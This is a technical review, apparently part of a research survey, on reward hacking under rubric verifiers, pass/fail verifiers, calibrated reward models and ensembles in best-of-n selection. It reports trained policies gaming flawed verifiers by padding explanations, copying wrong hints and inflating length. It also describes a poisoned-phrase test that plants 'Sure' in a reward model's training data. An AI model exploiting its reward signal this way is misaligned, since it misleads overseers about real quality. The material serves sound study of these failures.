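Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using a verifier to check each answer against a list of weighted criteria. They ran the same training with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models from different companies then checked the answers against the same criteria.

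Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identify the criteria that the verifier newly counts as met. They define the exploitation rate as the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it showed no upward trend, staying at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions.

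The weak verifier's errors eventually lowered quality on HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving. In further medical runs with the weak verifier, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise in exploitation. The panel is made of language models, and each configuration was trained only once, so the exact rates could vary.

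These rates suggest that best-of-n with the weak verifier would favour answers with more features that the panel rejects, because late in training the panel rejected most of the newly rewarded features. The rates do not give the share of answers that are exploits, because each answer must meet several criteria and the calculation includes only new credits.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. In about a third of the 53,447 cases, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In another third, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In most of the rest, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. Selecting with a stronger verifier would therefore reduce these errors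 without necessarily eliminating the kinds that both verifiers make.

A verifier that checks criteria accurately can't make up for criteria that are missing. After a policy was trained on medical questions with the strong verifier, the panel models preferred it to the original policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria. When they judged overall quality without the criteria, they preferred the original policy on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but its factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and its conciseness by 2.91.

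About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little of it penalised false or irrelevant material. Best-of-n with these criteria would probably favour long, inclusive answers again, even with a perfect verifier.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They sampled answers from the policy with the criteria in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it gave those answers with and without the criteria. The two probabilities moved closer as the policy learned to meet the criteria unprompted. In every run, their closeness peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward peaking, whereas the weak verifier's score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use this measure to choose which version of the policy to pass on to selection, although it would not detect faults in the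 criteria.

### Degraded verifiers and an exact check

A panel of language models can share the verifier's mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using a task with an exact answer. The policy's task was to name the features of a request that determined whether a set of access rules allowed or blocked it. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could calculate which features those were.

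The true reward combined how many of the cited features mattered with how fully the explanation covered a minimal set of features sufficient for the decision. Training a 4-billion-parameter policy on this reward raised its score on unseen rules from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated the training with verifiers they had deliberately made worse.

One degraded verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. It did not penalise irrelevant features, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, the policy cited eight features when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940 on unseen rules while the true reward fell to 0.667. Another verifier rewarded coverage without penalising extra citations. This also led to padding, with a proxy score of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

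Other errors did little harm. When the verifier used an outdated version of the rules, its scores were too low, but it still ranked most explanations correctly. The true reward reached 0.875 and 0.840 in two such runs. It reached 0.865 in a run that used a language model as the judge. These results fit the earlier point that a constant error in the score is harmless if it leaves the ranking unchanged.

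Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counted as half an error. This equals the probability that best-of-2 would select the worse explanation if ties were broken at random. The error was 0.208 for the verifier that checked only sufficiency and 0.504 for one that checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision.

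The size and direction of a verifier's selection error both helped predict the damage from training. For the same selection error and the same share of usable training steps, verifiers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. Overrating also did more damage in a second implementation, but the size of the difference was very uncertain. The sufficiency verifier did much less damage in that implementation, reducing true reward by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the first. The general ordering of damage is therefore more reliable than any numerical forecast of it.

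Selection error has two weaknesses as a guide to the effects of stacking. It averages over a fixed set of test explanations, whereas best-of-16 depends mostly on the highest-scoring ones. It is also measured before training changes the policy's answers. Once a policy pads nearly every explanation, a verifier that ignores padding may be much worse at telling that policy's samples apart. Developers should therefore measure selection error again on the trained policy's samples.

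The training runs also show how often ties can occur. With the verifier that checked only the decision, all the samples in a training group received the same reward on 137 of 150 steps. With the sufficiency verifier, this happened on 68 steps in one run and 51 in another. Best-of-n would choose at random among such samples, so it would add no further harm but would waste the extra computation.

### Selection after training with a pass/fail verifier

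Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training with a pass/fail verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones (exploits). If p is the share of answers that pass and q is the share of passing answers that are exploits, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q).

Training raises p, but it can raise q as well. Correctness falls when

p · (dq/dt) > (1 − q) · (dp/dt)

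where t is training time. The left side is the loss from exploits replacing correct answers, and the right side is the gain from more answers passing. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, for example, a one-point rise in p adds half a point of correctness if q stays fixed. A simultaneous rise in q of more than about 0.8 points cancels that gain.

Each rewarded exploit makes the policy more likely to produce similar answers, so exploits contribute to the growth in their share. In one simulation, correctness rose throughout when exploits began as 10% of passing answers, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell from the start when they began as 50%.

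Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its answers passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct. The hint and the initial mixture made the exploit unusually easy to learn, so these figures don't show how often such failures occur in practice.

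The earlier formula for choosing at random among passing answers shows what best-of-n would add to this result. If every prompt has the same p and q, the chance of returning a correct answer is

(1 − q) · (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

The table uses the fine-tuning mixture as a stand-in for the policy before reinforcement learning. The last two columns are calculated, not measured.

| Policy | Passing | Correct, one sample | Correct, best of 16 with the same verifier | Correct, best of 16 with a perfect selector |
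|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60% | 30% | 50% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 30% |

Selection with the flawed verifier would help the original policy but do almost nothing for the trained one. Combining training and selection gives a far worse result than selection alone, but the damage comes entirely from training. Under these assumptions, the formula never decreases as n grows, so selection with this kind of verifier cannot cause a reversal. A reward model with graded scores can, because it may rank exploits above correct answers, whereas a pass/fail verifier only gives them the same score.

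In this calculation, a perfect selector could still recover many correct answers, which suggests exploited errors. But the 30% figure is optimistic. If the trained model copies the hint every time on most prompts, more samples will not help on those prompts.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record cannot be used to tell which passing answers are wrong, because the verifier's output would be the same either way. Drawing more samples and checking them with the same verifier does not solve this problem, but auditing some passing answers for correctness provides new information. They used these audits to make known exploits less likely, adjusting each update so that it did not directly slow the rise in the pass rate. Correctness then reached 97.2% when they audited every passing answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

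### The missing crossed experiment

None of these six studies fully crosses the training reward with the selection reward and scores every combination independently.

| Task | Training reward | Selection reward | Final measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-assisted answers | Learned reward model | Same model | People |
| Programming | Tests | Tests | Tests |
| Images | Object detector | Vision-language model | Two other models; people for some comparisons |
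| Medical and science answers | Weak or strong verifier | None | Panel of models |
| Explaining access decisions | Exact or degraded verifier | None | Exact calculation |
| Replacing digits | Partial check | None | Exact check |

Earlier experiments only partly fill this gap. Balashankar and colleagues measured InfAlign's gains with a larger reward model, but used the same smaller one to train the policy and select its responses. Chow and colleagues varied the training signal and checked answers against known solutions, but used a single learned verifier to choose the final answer.

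A full cross would need two reward models, A and B, fitted to separate sets of comparisons. The developer would train one policy on each, draw a fixed set of samples from both policies, and let each reward model choose from both sets. People would then rate all four groups of winners. Write Q(A,B) for the average rating when A trains the policy and B selects. The cost of using the same reward model twice is

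½ · [Q(A,B) + Q(B,A) − Q(A,A) − Q(B,B)]

A positive result would mean that reward models are worse at selecting from policies trained against them. If B were simply more accurate than A, its advantage would be added once and subtracted once, so it would largely cancel. Reduced sample diversity could not explain the difference either, because A and B would select from the same samples. Repeating the experiment with policies trained for best-of-n would show whether such training increases the effect.

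## Whether inference-aware objectives conceal reward model errors

Training a policy for best-of-n raises the reward model's score for the selected answer without correcting any of the reward model's errors. A possible objection to inference-aware objectives is therefore that they make a flawed reward model look more successful than it is. This objection is an inference from the mathematics and experiments below.

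*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns that in optimisation of any kind, "measured progress can conceal unchanged or deteriorating task performance." In one example, a revised prompt raised a language model judge's acceptance rate for rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by borrowing the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The developers could see the problem only because they had a second measurement that they were not optimising.

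### Calibration keeps every mistake in order

Balashankar and colleagues prove that converting raw scores to reward quantiles never reverses the order of two answers to the same prompt. So if the reward model ranks a wrong answer above a correct one, exact calibration preserves that error.

Here is an invented example with three answers to one prompt.

| Answer | Raw score | Quantile u | exp(10u), as a share of its maximum |
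|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent but wrong | 2.1 | 0.95 | 61% |
| Correct | 1.4 | 0.80 | 14% |
| Refusal | −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.03% |

After the transformation, the wrong answer earns more than four times the reward of the correct one. Exact calibration makes no difference at deployment, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards and would pick the wrong answer from these three with or without it.

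The word "miscalibrated" can mislead here because it doesn't refer to the reward model's accuracy. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts and compared each score with the answer's rank. The average gap was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Squaring the scores or taking their square root still left a gap above 0.15, while calibrating each prompt separately cut it to 0.02. But the ranks come from the reward model itself, so a scorer that assigned random numbers to answers would also do very well after calibration.

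### A win rate that a worthless scorer can match

If scores never tie, InfAlign's theory predicts the same proxy win rate after best-of-n for any reward model, whether accurate or worthless.

The table reuses the earlier case of training on exp(10u) to a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, then applying best-of-4. The reward models are invented. The last column compares the true quality of the trained policy's selected answer with that of the reference policy's, using the same reward model to select both.

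| Reward model's ranking | Proxy win rate | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% |
| Correct, except that the top hundredth are really the worst answers | 90% | 52% |
| Random | 90% | 50% |
| Exactly reversed | 90% | 10% |

The KL divergence is also the same in every row, so a plot of proxy win rate against KL would not distinguish the best of these reward models from the worst.

The second row shows that even the true win rate can hide harm, because it doesn't measure how badly the policy loses. A 52% win rate looks like a small improvement, but the trained policy returns one of the worst possible answers 41% of the time. In the earlier calculation for this reward model, training lowered the average true quantile of deployed answers from 0.77 to 0.57.

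Any guarantee about true quality requires an assumption about the reward model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that properly tuned best-of-n is optimal for achieving a high win rate, but only under conditions on the quality of the reference model and the reward model. Even under those conditions, it finds that best-of-n remains vulnerable to reward hacking. InfAlign's independence theorem has no condition on the reward model's accuracy, so it applies only to proxy scores.

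The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum. A policy could not learn to satisfy a random scorer on new prompts, because no pattern carries over from one prompt to the next. A real training run would therefore fall well short of 90%, and the shortfall would show that the scorer was faulty. This check fails for errors that are easy to learn. For example, a reward model that scored answers purely by length could still produce an excellent training curve.

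The problem also occurs without inference-aware objectives, because it comes from using the same proxy for optimisation and evaluation. Best-of-n applied to the reference policy gives a mean proxy quantile of n/(n+1) with any scorer, and the proxy quantiles after training on u or log u don't depend on the scorer either. With raw rewards, the proxy win rate does depend on how the scores are distributed, but a worthless scorer can have the same distribution as a good one.

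Calibration removes one warning sign. A raw score ten standard deviations above all the others suggests that something has gone wrong, but calibration converts it to a quantile of at most 1, which looks unremarkable. Developers can keep the warning sign by recording raw scores during training, even if the policy never learns from them.

### How independent the judge is

The gains reported for InfAlign do not rest on the smaller proxy reward model alone, because the larger PaLM-2 M judged the results. A sound judge would have found no improvement if the proxy had been worthless, so the gains are good evidence that the training did more than raise the proxy's score.

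The judge is only partly independent of the reward model, however, because both learned from the same preference datasets. A larger model may avoid mistakes that a smaller one makes for lack of capacity, but both can learn the same mistakes from the data. If annotators tended to prefer longer answers regardless of content, both models could overrate length, and the judge would score padding as an improvement.

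The judge, PaLM-2 M, is about 76–78% accurate. Some of its apparent errors may be noise in the labels, because people often disagree about preferences.

Random errors would also make InfAlign look worse, not better. Let w be the true win rate and a the judge's accuracy, and suppose that the judge is equally likely to err whichever side deserves to win. The measured win rate is then

a·w + (1 − a)·(1 − w)

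With a = 0.77, a true win rate of 60% appears as about 55%.

Errors that the judge shares with the reward model can make a worse policy look better. Suppose the trained policy's deployed answers are as good as the reference policy's on 80% of prompts. On the other 20% they are worse, but contain something that both the reward model and the judge overrate. The true win rate is 40%, but a judge with no other errors would report 60%. High accuracy on ordinary preference pairs would not rule this out, because such pairs may contain few of the unusual answers that optimisation finds.

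Using the same judge for every method makes the comparison fairer, but the judge may still share errors with the reward model. A policy trained on exp(10u) produces more answers from the top of the reward model's ranking than one trained on u or log u. If the shared errors are concentrated there, InfAlign would benefit from them more than methods that emphasise the top less.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends that researchers state what an independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as the truth. By that standard, the PaLM-2 M results measure agreement with a larger model that learned from the same human preferences. Balashankar and colleagues describe a second judge, a PaLM-XL model prompted to rank answers without being shown examples. It could help check for errors in the preference data, but the appendix that describes it gives only its instructions,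 not win rates.

### What the poisoned-phrase test measures

The most direct reply to the objection is an experiment in which Balashankar and colleagues planted an error in the reward model. They added a fixed phrase to the start of preferred answers in the training data: "Sure" for helpfulness, and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" for harmlessness. A reward model could then predict many preferences from the phrase alone. In the test data, they added the phrase to the rejected answers instead, so a model that relied on it would choose wrongly. The calibrated reward models were more accurate on this test than the uncalibrated ones, and the researchers conclude that calibration reduces reward hacking.

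This is puzzling because a step that preserves the order of answers should not change pairwise accuracy. If the poisoned model scores the worse answer higher, any strictly increasing function of its score will also rank that answer higher. Accuracy could still change in a few ways.

- **Ties.** A quantile estimated from 100 samples gives two answers the same value if no sampled score falls between theirs. Suppose a model is right on 30% of the poisoned pairs, and coarse quantiles turn a random fifth of all pairs into ties. Counting each tie as half correct raises accuracy to 34%, although calibration has not corrected a single ranking.
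- **Approximation.** InfAlign's designers also tested a cheaper calibration that fits the scores at a few chosen quantiles. Its formula changes from one band of scores to the next, so it can swap answers near a boundary. Nothing in the formula makes such swaps favour the better answer.
- **Retraining.** If calibration involves fitting a new reward model, the new model can rank answers differently.

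The last of these explanations is the most likely. Balashankar and colleagues note that the test used a different kind of calibration, with a pointwise loss that gives each answer its own target instead of comparing two answers. They do not explain why this should make the model rely less on the phrase.

One possible reason is that the phrase alone can explain the labels in poisoned pairs, so a model trained on pairs can fit those labels without learning much else. If the pointwise targets came from the reference policy's ordinary answers, where the phrase is presumably less common, the model would need other features to predict them. That would be an improvement, but it would come from training the scorer differently, so it would not show that exact calibration, as defined in InfAlign's theory, can correct a wrong ranking.

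The poisoned-phrase test also examines only the reward model. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 scoring methods for robots, finds three ways to validate a scorer: checking its agreement with human labels, measuring the performance of a policy trained on it, and testing how it behaves under a search for inputs that it scores wrongly. The poisoned-phrase test is of the first kind. It uses a fixed set of pairs, although the researchers chose them to expose a particular weakness.

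Testing the deployed system would require training one policy on each poisoned reward model, applying best-of-n to both policies, and counting how many of the returned answers open with "Sure". People would then need to judge those answers, because "Sure" is harmless at the start of a good answer.

### What calibration can correct

Calibration does fix differences in scale between prompts. Suppose the proxy scores of the reference policy's answers are normally distributed on two prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 3 on the second. KL-regularised training with β = 1 moves the policy 0.5 nats from the reference on the first prompt and 4.5 nats on the second. This difference may arise only because the reward model spreads its scores more widely on some topics. After calibration, training moves the policy equally far from the reference on both prompts. This follows from the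 independence theorem, which also makes the predicted win rate uninformative.

Treating prompts equally can reduce overoptimisation if the reward model is unreliable on the prompts where its scores vary most. Balashankar and colleagues found that better calibration improved the trade-off between win rate, as measured by PaLM-2 M, and KL divergence. Calibrating with one reference answer per prompt gave little or no benefit, and using 100 gave the best results.

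The correction has a drawback on prompts where the answers barely differ. If every answer to a simple factual question is correct, the raw scores may be close together, and ordinary training hardly changes the policy. Converting the scores to quantiles spreads them across the whole range from 0 to 1, so the policy learns from differences that may be mostly noise as strongly as it would on a prompt where the answers vary greatly in quality.

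Calibration can even change how answers rank when a developer adds several rewards together. In the invented example below, helpfulness has a much wider raw scale than harmlessness, so it almost entirely determines the total.

| Answer | Helpfulness, raw | Harmlessness, raw | Raw total | Helpfulness, quantile | Harmlessness, quantile | Quantile total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
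| B | 6 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

One answer can beat another on the sum of the raw rewards but lose if the developer calibrates each reward before adding them. Calibration doesn't change how each reward ranks the answers, so it helps when the error comes from how the rewards were combined, but not when one of them ranks the answers wrongly. InfAlign keeps helpfulness and harmlessness separate in its experiments and leaves combined rewards to future work.

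The InfAlign paper lists three suspected causes of reward hacking: training data that do not fully specify what people want, the mismatch between learning from pairs of answers and scoring single ones, and careless transformations that let one reward dominate. For the data problem, it points to changes in how developers train reward models, which it says could be combined with its own method. This suggests that InfAlign was never meant to repair a reward model that has learned the wrong preferences.

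### Why auditing single samples misleads

If the errors don't show up in proxy scores, a developer needs people to read some answers. Reading ordinary samples from the policy can badly understate the problem. Suppose 5% of a policy's answers to every prompt are exploits, and each exploit outscores every honest answer. Best-of-n returns an exploit whenever at least one appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

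| Samples per request | Returned answers that are exploits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 16 | 56% |
| 64 | 96% |

An auditor who read 100 single samples would find about five exploits and might consider the policy acceptable, even though users of best-of-16 would receive an exploit more than half the time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) explains more generally that drawing more candidates increases the chance of choosing one whose proxy score greatly overstates its quality.

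A 5% exploit rate can be much less harmful under best-of-n when the exploits are concentrated on a few prompts than when they are spread across all of them. If 5% of prompts always produce exploits and the rest never do, best-of-16 still returns an exploit only 5% of the time. Auditing one sample per prompt cannot distinguish these cases, so a developer needs several samples per prompt to predict the effect of selection.

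Auditing the answers that selection returns is simpler. An auditor who reads 300 of them, each from a different randomly chosen prompt, and finds no exploits can be about 95% confident that users receive exploits less than 1% of the time. If exploits are equally common on every prompt and are always selected when they appear, an auditor reading single samples would need to read about 4,800 without finding an exploit to be equally confident. Both audits require the policy to generate about 4,800 answers, but the first requires people to read only one in sixteen.

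The choice between evaluating single samples and evaluating deployed answers matters more for policies trained for best-of-n. In the exp(10u) example, about 12% of single samples come from the faulty top hundredth, compared with 41% of deployed answers. Single samples can also make such a policy look worse than it is. A developer who looked only at them would have rejected the mathematics policy that Ousherovitch and Tewari trained for 64 attempts.

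### Which version of the objection survives

InfAlign's gains appeared under a partly independent judge on two tasks and at several values of n, so the evidence does not support the claim that they are an illusion. There is little reason to think inference-aware objectives are unique in hiding reward model errors, since any method evaluated by proxy win rate has the same weakness.

An inference-aware objective can conceal reward model errors when one proxy reward both selects the answers and assigns the credit. The objective then contains no information about which of the proxy's preferences are wrong, and a rising win rate after selection is not evidence that the proxy is sound. If the errors are among the answers the proxy ranks highest, training for best-of-n can make them more common while every metric the developer is optimising improves.

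This objection only partly applies to Chow and colleagues' method, because the true reward assigns the credit during training and so the training objective reflects the verifier's mistakes. But the verifier does not improve. A policy that has learned to avoid outputs the verifier misjudges will make the verifier look more reliable than it is, and a developer who then uses the same verifier with a different policy should expect the mistakes to return.

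## Using separate or ensembled rewards for selection

If training has taught a policy to exploit one reward model, the developer can use a different one to choose among the policy's samples. The second model must not overrate the same answers as the first, but it doesn't have to be more accurate overall. Developers can also combine the scores of several reward models, known as an ensemble, and use the combined score for training, selection or both.

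### When a second reward model helps

The earlier policy produces exploits 5% of the time on every prompt. With the training reward as selector, best-of-16 returns an exploit 56% of the time. If a different selection reward is just as likely to pick an exploit as any other answer, best-of-16 returns one 5% of the time, the same rate as a single sample. If the selection reward ranks every exploit below every other answer, best-of-16 returns an exploit only when all 16 samples are exploits, which has a probability of 0.05¹⁶, or about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹.

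A small overlap between the two models' errors removes much of this protection. Suppose a fifth of the exploits, or 1% of all samples, also outscore every honest answer on the second model, which scores the other exploits no differently from honest answers. Best-of-16 then returns an exploit about 18% of the time, largely because it selects a shared exploit whenever one appears among the 16 samples.

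The benefit differs when the errors are random noise. In the earlier normal-distribution example, the training reward was the true value plus an independent error of equal variance. Training followed by best-of-16 with the same reward gave a true value of 2.25. The table adds a second reward model, B, which is as accurate as the first, A, but has errors independent of A's.

| Training reward | Selection reward | True value | Selection reward minus true value |
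|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| A | B | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| A | Average of A and B | 2.44 | 1.22 |

Switching from A to B stops selection from inflating A's score any further, but users get no better answers. Training did not change the spread of true values or errors, so A ranks the trained policy's samples as well as it ranked samples before training. In this case, the crossed experiment proposed earlier would show no loss from using the same reward model for both training and selection.

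Averaging A and B improves selection in this case because their errors partly cancel. With exploits, though, averaging can bring the problem back. If A overrates an exploit by ten points and B neither rewards nor penalises it, the average still overrates it by five, which may be enough for it to be selected every time. The developer therefore needs to know whether A's remaining errors are scattered noise, which favours combining the models, or exploits that training has made common, which favours leaving A out of selection.

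### Conservative ensembles

Early work on ensembles tried to combine several reward models without letting one bad score decide the result. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) repeated the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxy reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, which set the initial values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

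They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), and the mean minus λ times the variance between members (uncertainty-weighted optimisation). The invented scores below show how these differ when λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
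| Exploits one model | 3.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 | 0.64 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Exploits all five | 0.9, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The mean ranks the answer that only one reward model overrates above the good answer, but the two conservative rules do not. All three rules rank the answer that every model overrates above the good answer.

Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold scores exceeded the single-proxy average by up to about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. (The abstract gives the largest gain as 70%.) Neither conservative rule showed any overoptimisation, but averaging did when the labels were noisy.

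With PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, the variance between the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, compared with about 20% when it trained on the uncertainty-weighted score. The policy trained on the mean was apparently moving towards answers that only some members overrated.

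These are strong results for errors that vary with the random seed, but like Gao and colleagues' experiments, they leave out errors that come from human annotators. The team also tested the ensembles on best-of-n and PPO separately, so the gains do not show whether an ensemble would help when developers train a policy and then select from its outputs.

### Errors that every member shares

The results were less encouraging with preferences from real annotators. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Each run used a different random seed and therefore a different sample of text. They then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

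At any given size, these models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference pairs, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. Their best-of-n selections differed far more. Two of the largest models selected the same summary out of 16 about 57% of the time when they had the same pretraining, and 40% of the time when they did not.

The table shows how the largest models scored summaries that one of them had chosen.

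| Scorer | One sample | Best of 64 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that chose the summary | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Models with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Models with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

The gain was 89% of what was claimed when measured by models with the same pretraining, and 76% when measured by models with different pretraining. Even the lower figure could overstate the gain, since all the models were trained on the same comparisons.

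Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models. On summarisation with best-of-64, selecting with a single reward model of the largest size gave an average win rate of 85.3% against the supervised policy. Averaging the rewards of five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging those of five with different pretraining raised it to 90.0%. For helpful dialogue with best-of-32, the corresponding win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. How the rewards were combined mattered less than which models were in the ensemble, and the plain mean usually did as well as any other rule.

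Under reinforcement learning, using an ensemble of differently pretrained reward models delayed overoptimisation but did not prevent it. On the dialogue task, with the smallest reward models and a penalty weight of 0.025, the policy scored −0.35 after training on a single reward model and 1.22 after training on the mean of five differently pretrained ones. With the same ensemble and twice the penalty weight, it scored 1.75, so the policy trained with the weaker penalty had still overoptimised the ensemble.

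Some exploits raised the reward from every model in the ensemble, and so raised the ensemble's reward too. Training for helpfulness increased the share of answers formatted as lists from roughly 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but that all members can make the same extrapolation errors far from the training data.

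The choice of judge also affected the results. The win rates above came from a larger T5 model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble. When the team instead prompted PaLM-2, which had not been trained on those preferences, they again found that ensembles beat single models, but they saw more overoptimisation under reinforcement learning. This adds to the earlier doubts about the judge used for InfAlign.

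### What has to differ

These experiments suggest which differences between a training reward and a selection reward are worth paying for.

| Difference | Errors it can separate | Errors that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Accidents of one training run | Anything learned from shared data or pretraining |
| Sample of comparisons | Noise and gaps in one sample | Habits common to the annotators |
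| Pretraining | Ways of extrapolating beyond the comparisons | Biases in the comparisons |
| Architecture or developer | Weaknesses of one model family | Mistakes common to many language models |
| Instructions or rubric | Qualities that one set of criteria omits | Qualities that both omit |

Training reward models on separate preference data helps less than one might hope. Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on non-overlapping parts of a preference dataset, then used one to train a policy and the other to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but the gap between them grew as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this gap may understate the overoptimisation, because both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data.

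Choosing a second scorer from another developer helps, but a strong one may still make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also for models that were individually accurate. A developer who picks the two most accurate scorers may therefore find that their errors are less independent than expected. This evidence is indirect, because answering multiple-choice questions is a different task from scoring free-form text.

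In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel reversed its verdict when its members stopped using the rubric, so selecting with another company's model but the same rubric would leave the rubric's omissions in place.

The weak and strong verifiers in that experiment made similar kinds of mistake, but not necessarily on the same answers. Two verifiers can both tend to accept half-complete answers and still be wrong about different ones. How often they overrate the same answer is what matters for selection, and a developer can only find this out by scoring the same set of answers with both.

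### How much correlated models add

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what correlation costs. Suppose J reward models have errors of equal variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The error of their mean score has variance

σ² · ( 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J )

which is the same as for a group of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. With ρ = 0.5, five models are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of additional models can be worth more than two.

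In the normal example, this limits how much true value best-of-16 can add.

| Selector | Worth in independent models | True value added |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 1.25 |
| Five models, ρ = 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.40 |
| Unlimited models, ρ = 0.5 | 2 | 1.44 |
| Five models, ρ = 0 | 5 | 1.61 |
| Perfect selector | – | 1.77 |

A developer with five moderately correlated reward models would gain more by replacing them with less correlated ones than by adding hundreds that are just as correlated.

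Disagreement between ensemble members can't reveal the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by substitution. Let q be an answer's true quality, and let h be any amount that varies from answer to answer. Replace q with q + h and subtract h from every model's error, and all the scores stay the same. For example, five reward models that all overrate long answers give the same scores as five accurate models would if long answers really were better. Uncertainty-weighted selection penalises disagreement, so it can't detect this kind of exploit.

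Detecting shared errors requires an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. A single stronger judge is an imperfect anchor because its own noise looks like an error that all the models share. Suppose the reward models have independent errors with variance 1, and the judge's noise also has variance 1. The models' errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.5 when measured against that judge, although the real correlation is zero.

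Two anchors with independent errors solve this problem. The developer measures each reward model's error once against each anchor, then calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which removes noise that appears in only one set. The method works best when the anchors judge in different ways, as an exact test and a held-out model do, because two similar language models could share errors.

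Afrin and Shihab also bound the harm from selection. If the errors have sufficiently light tails, the expected quality lost by choosing the highest-scoring of K answers instead of the truly best one is at most

2 · √( 2v · log K )

where v limits the spread of the ensemble's average error. Going from 16 samples to 256 raises this bound by a factor of only √2, but v still contains every error that the members share.

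### Why a good teacher can be a poor selector

Training and selection also require different properties of a reward model. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a reward model's accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, from its reward variance, the variance of its scores over the policy's own answers. They prove that low reward variance slows training no matter how accurate the reward model is. The minimum time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so it doubles when the variance falls by a factor of eight.

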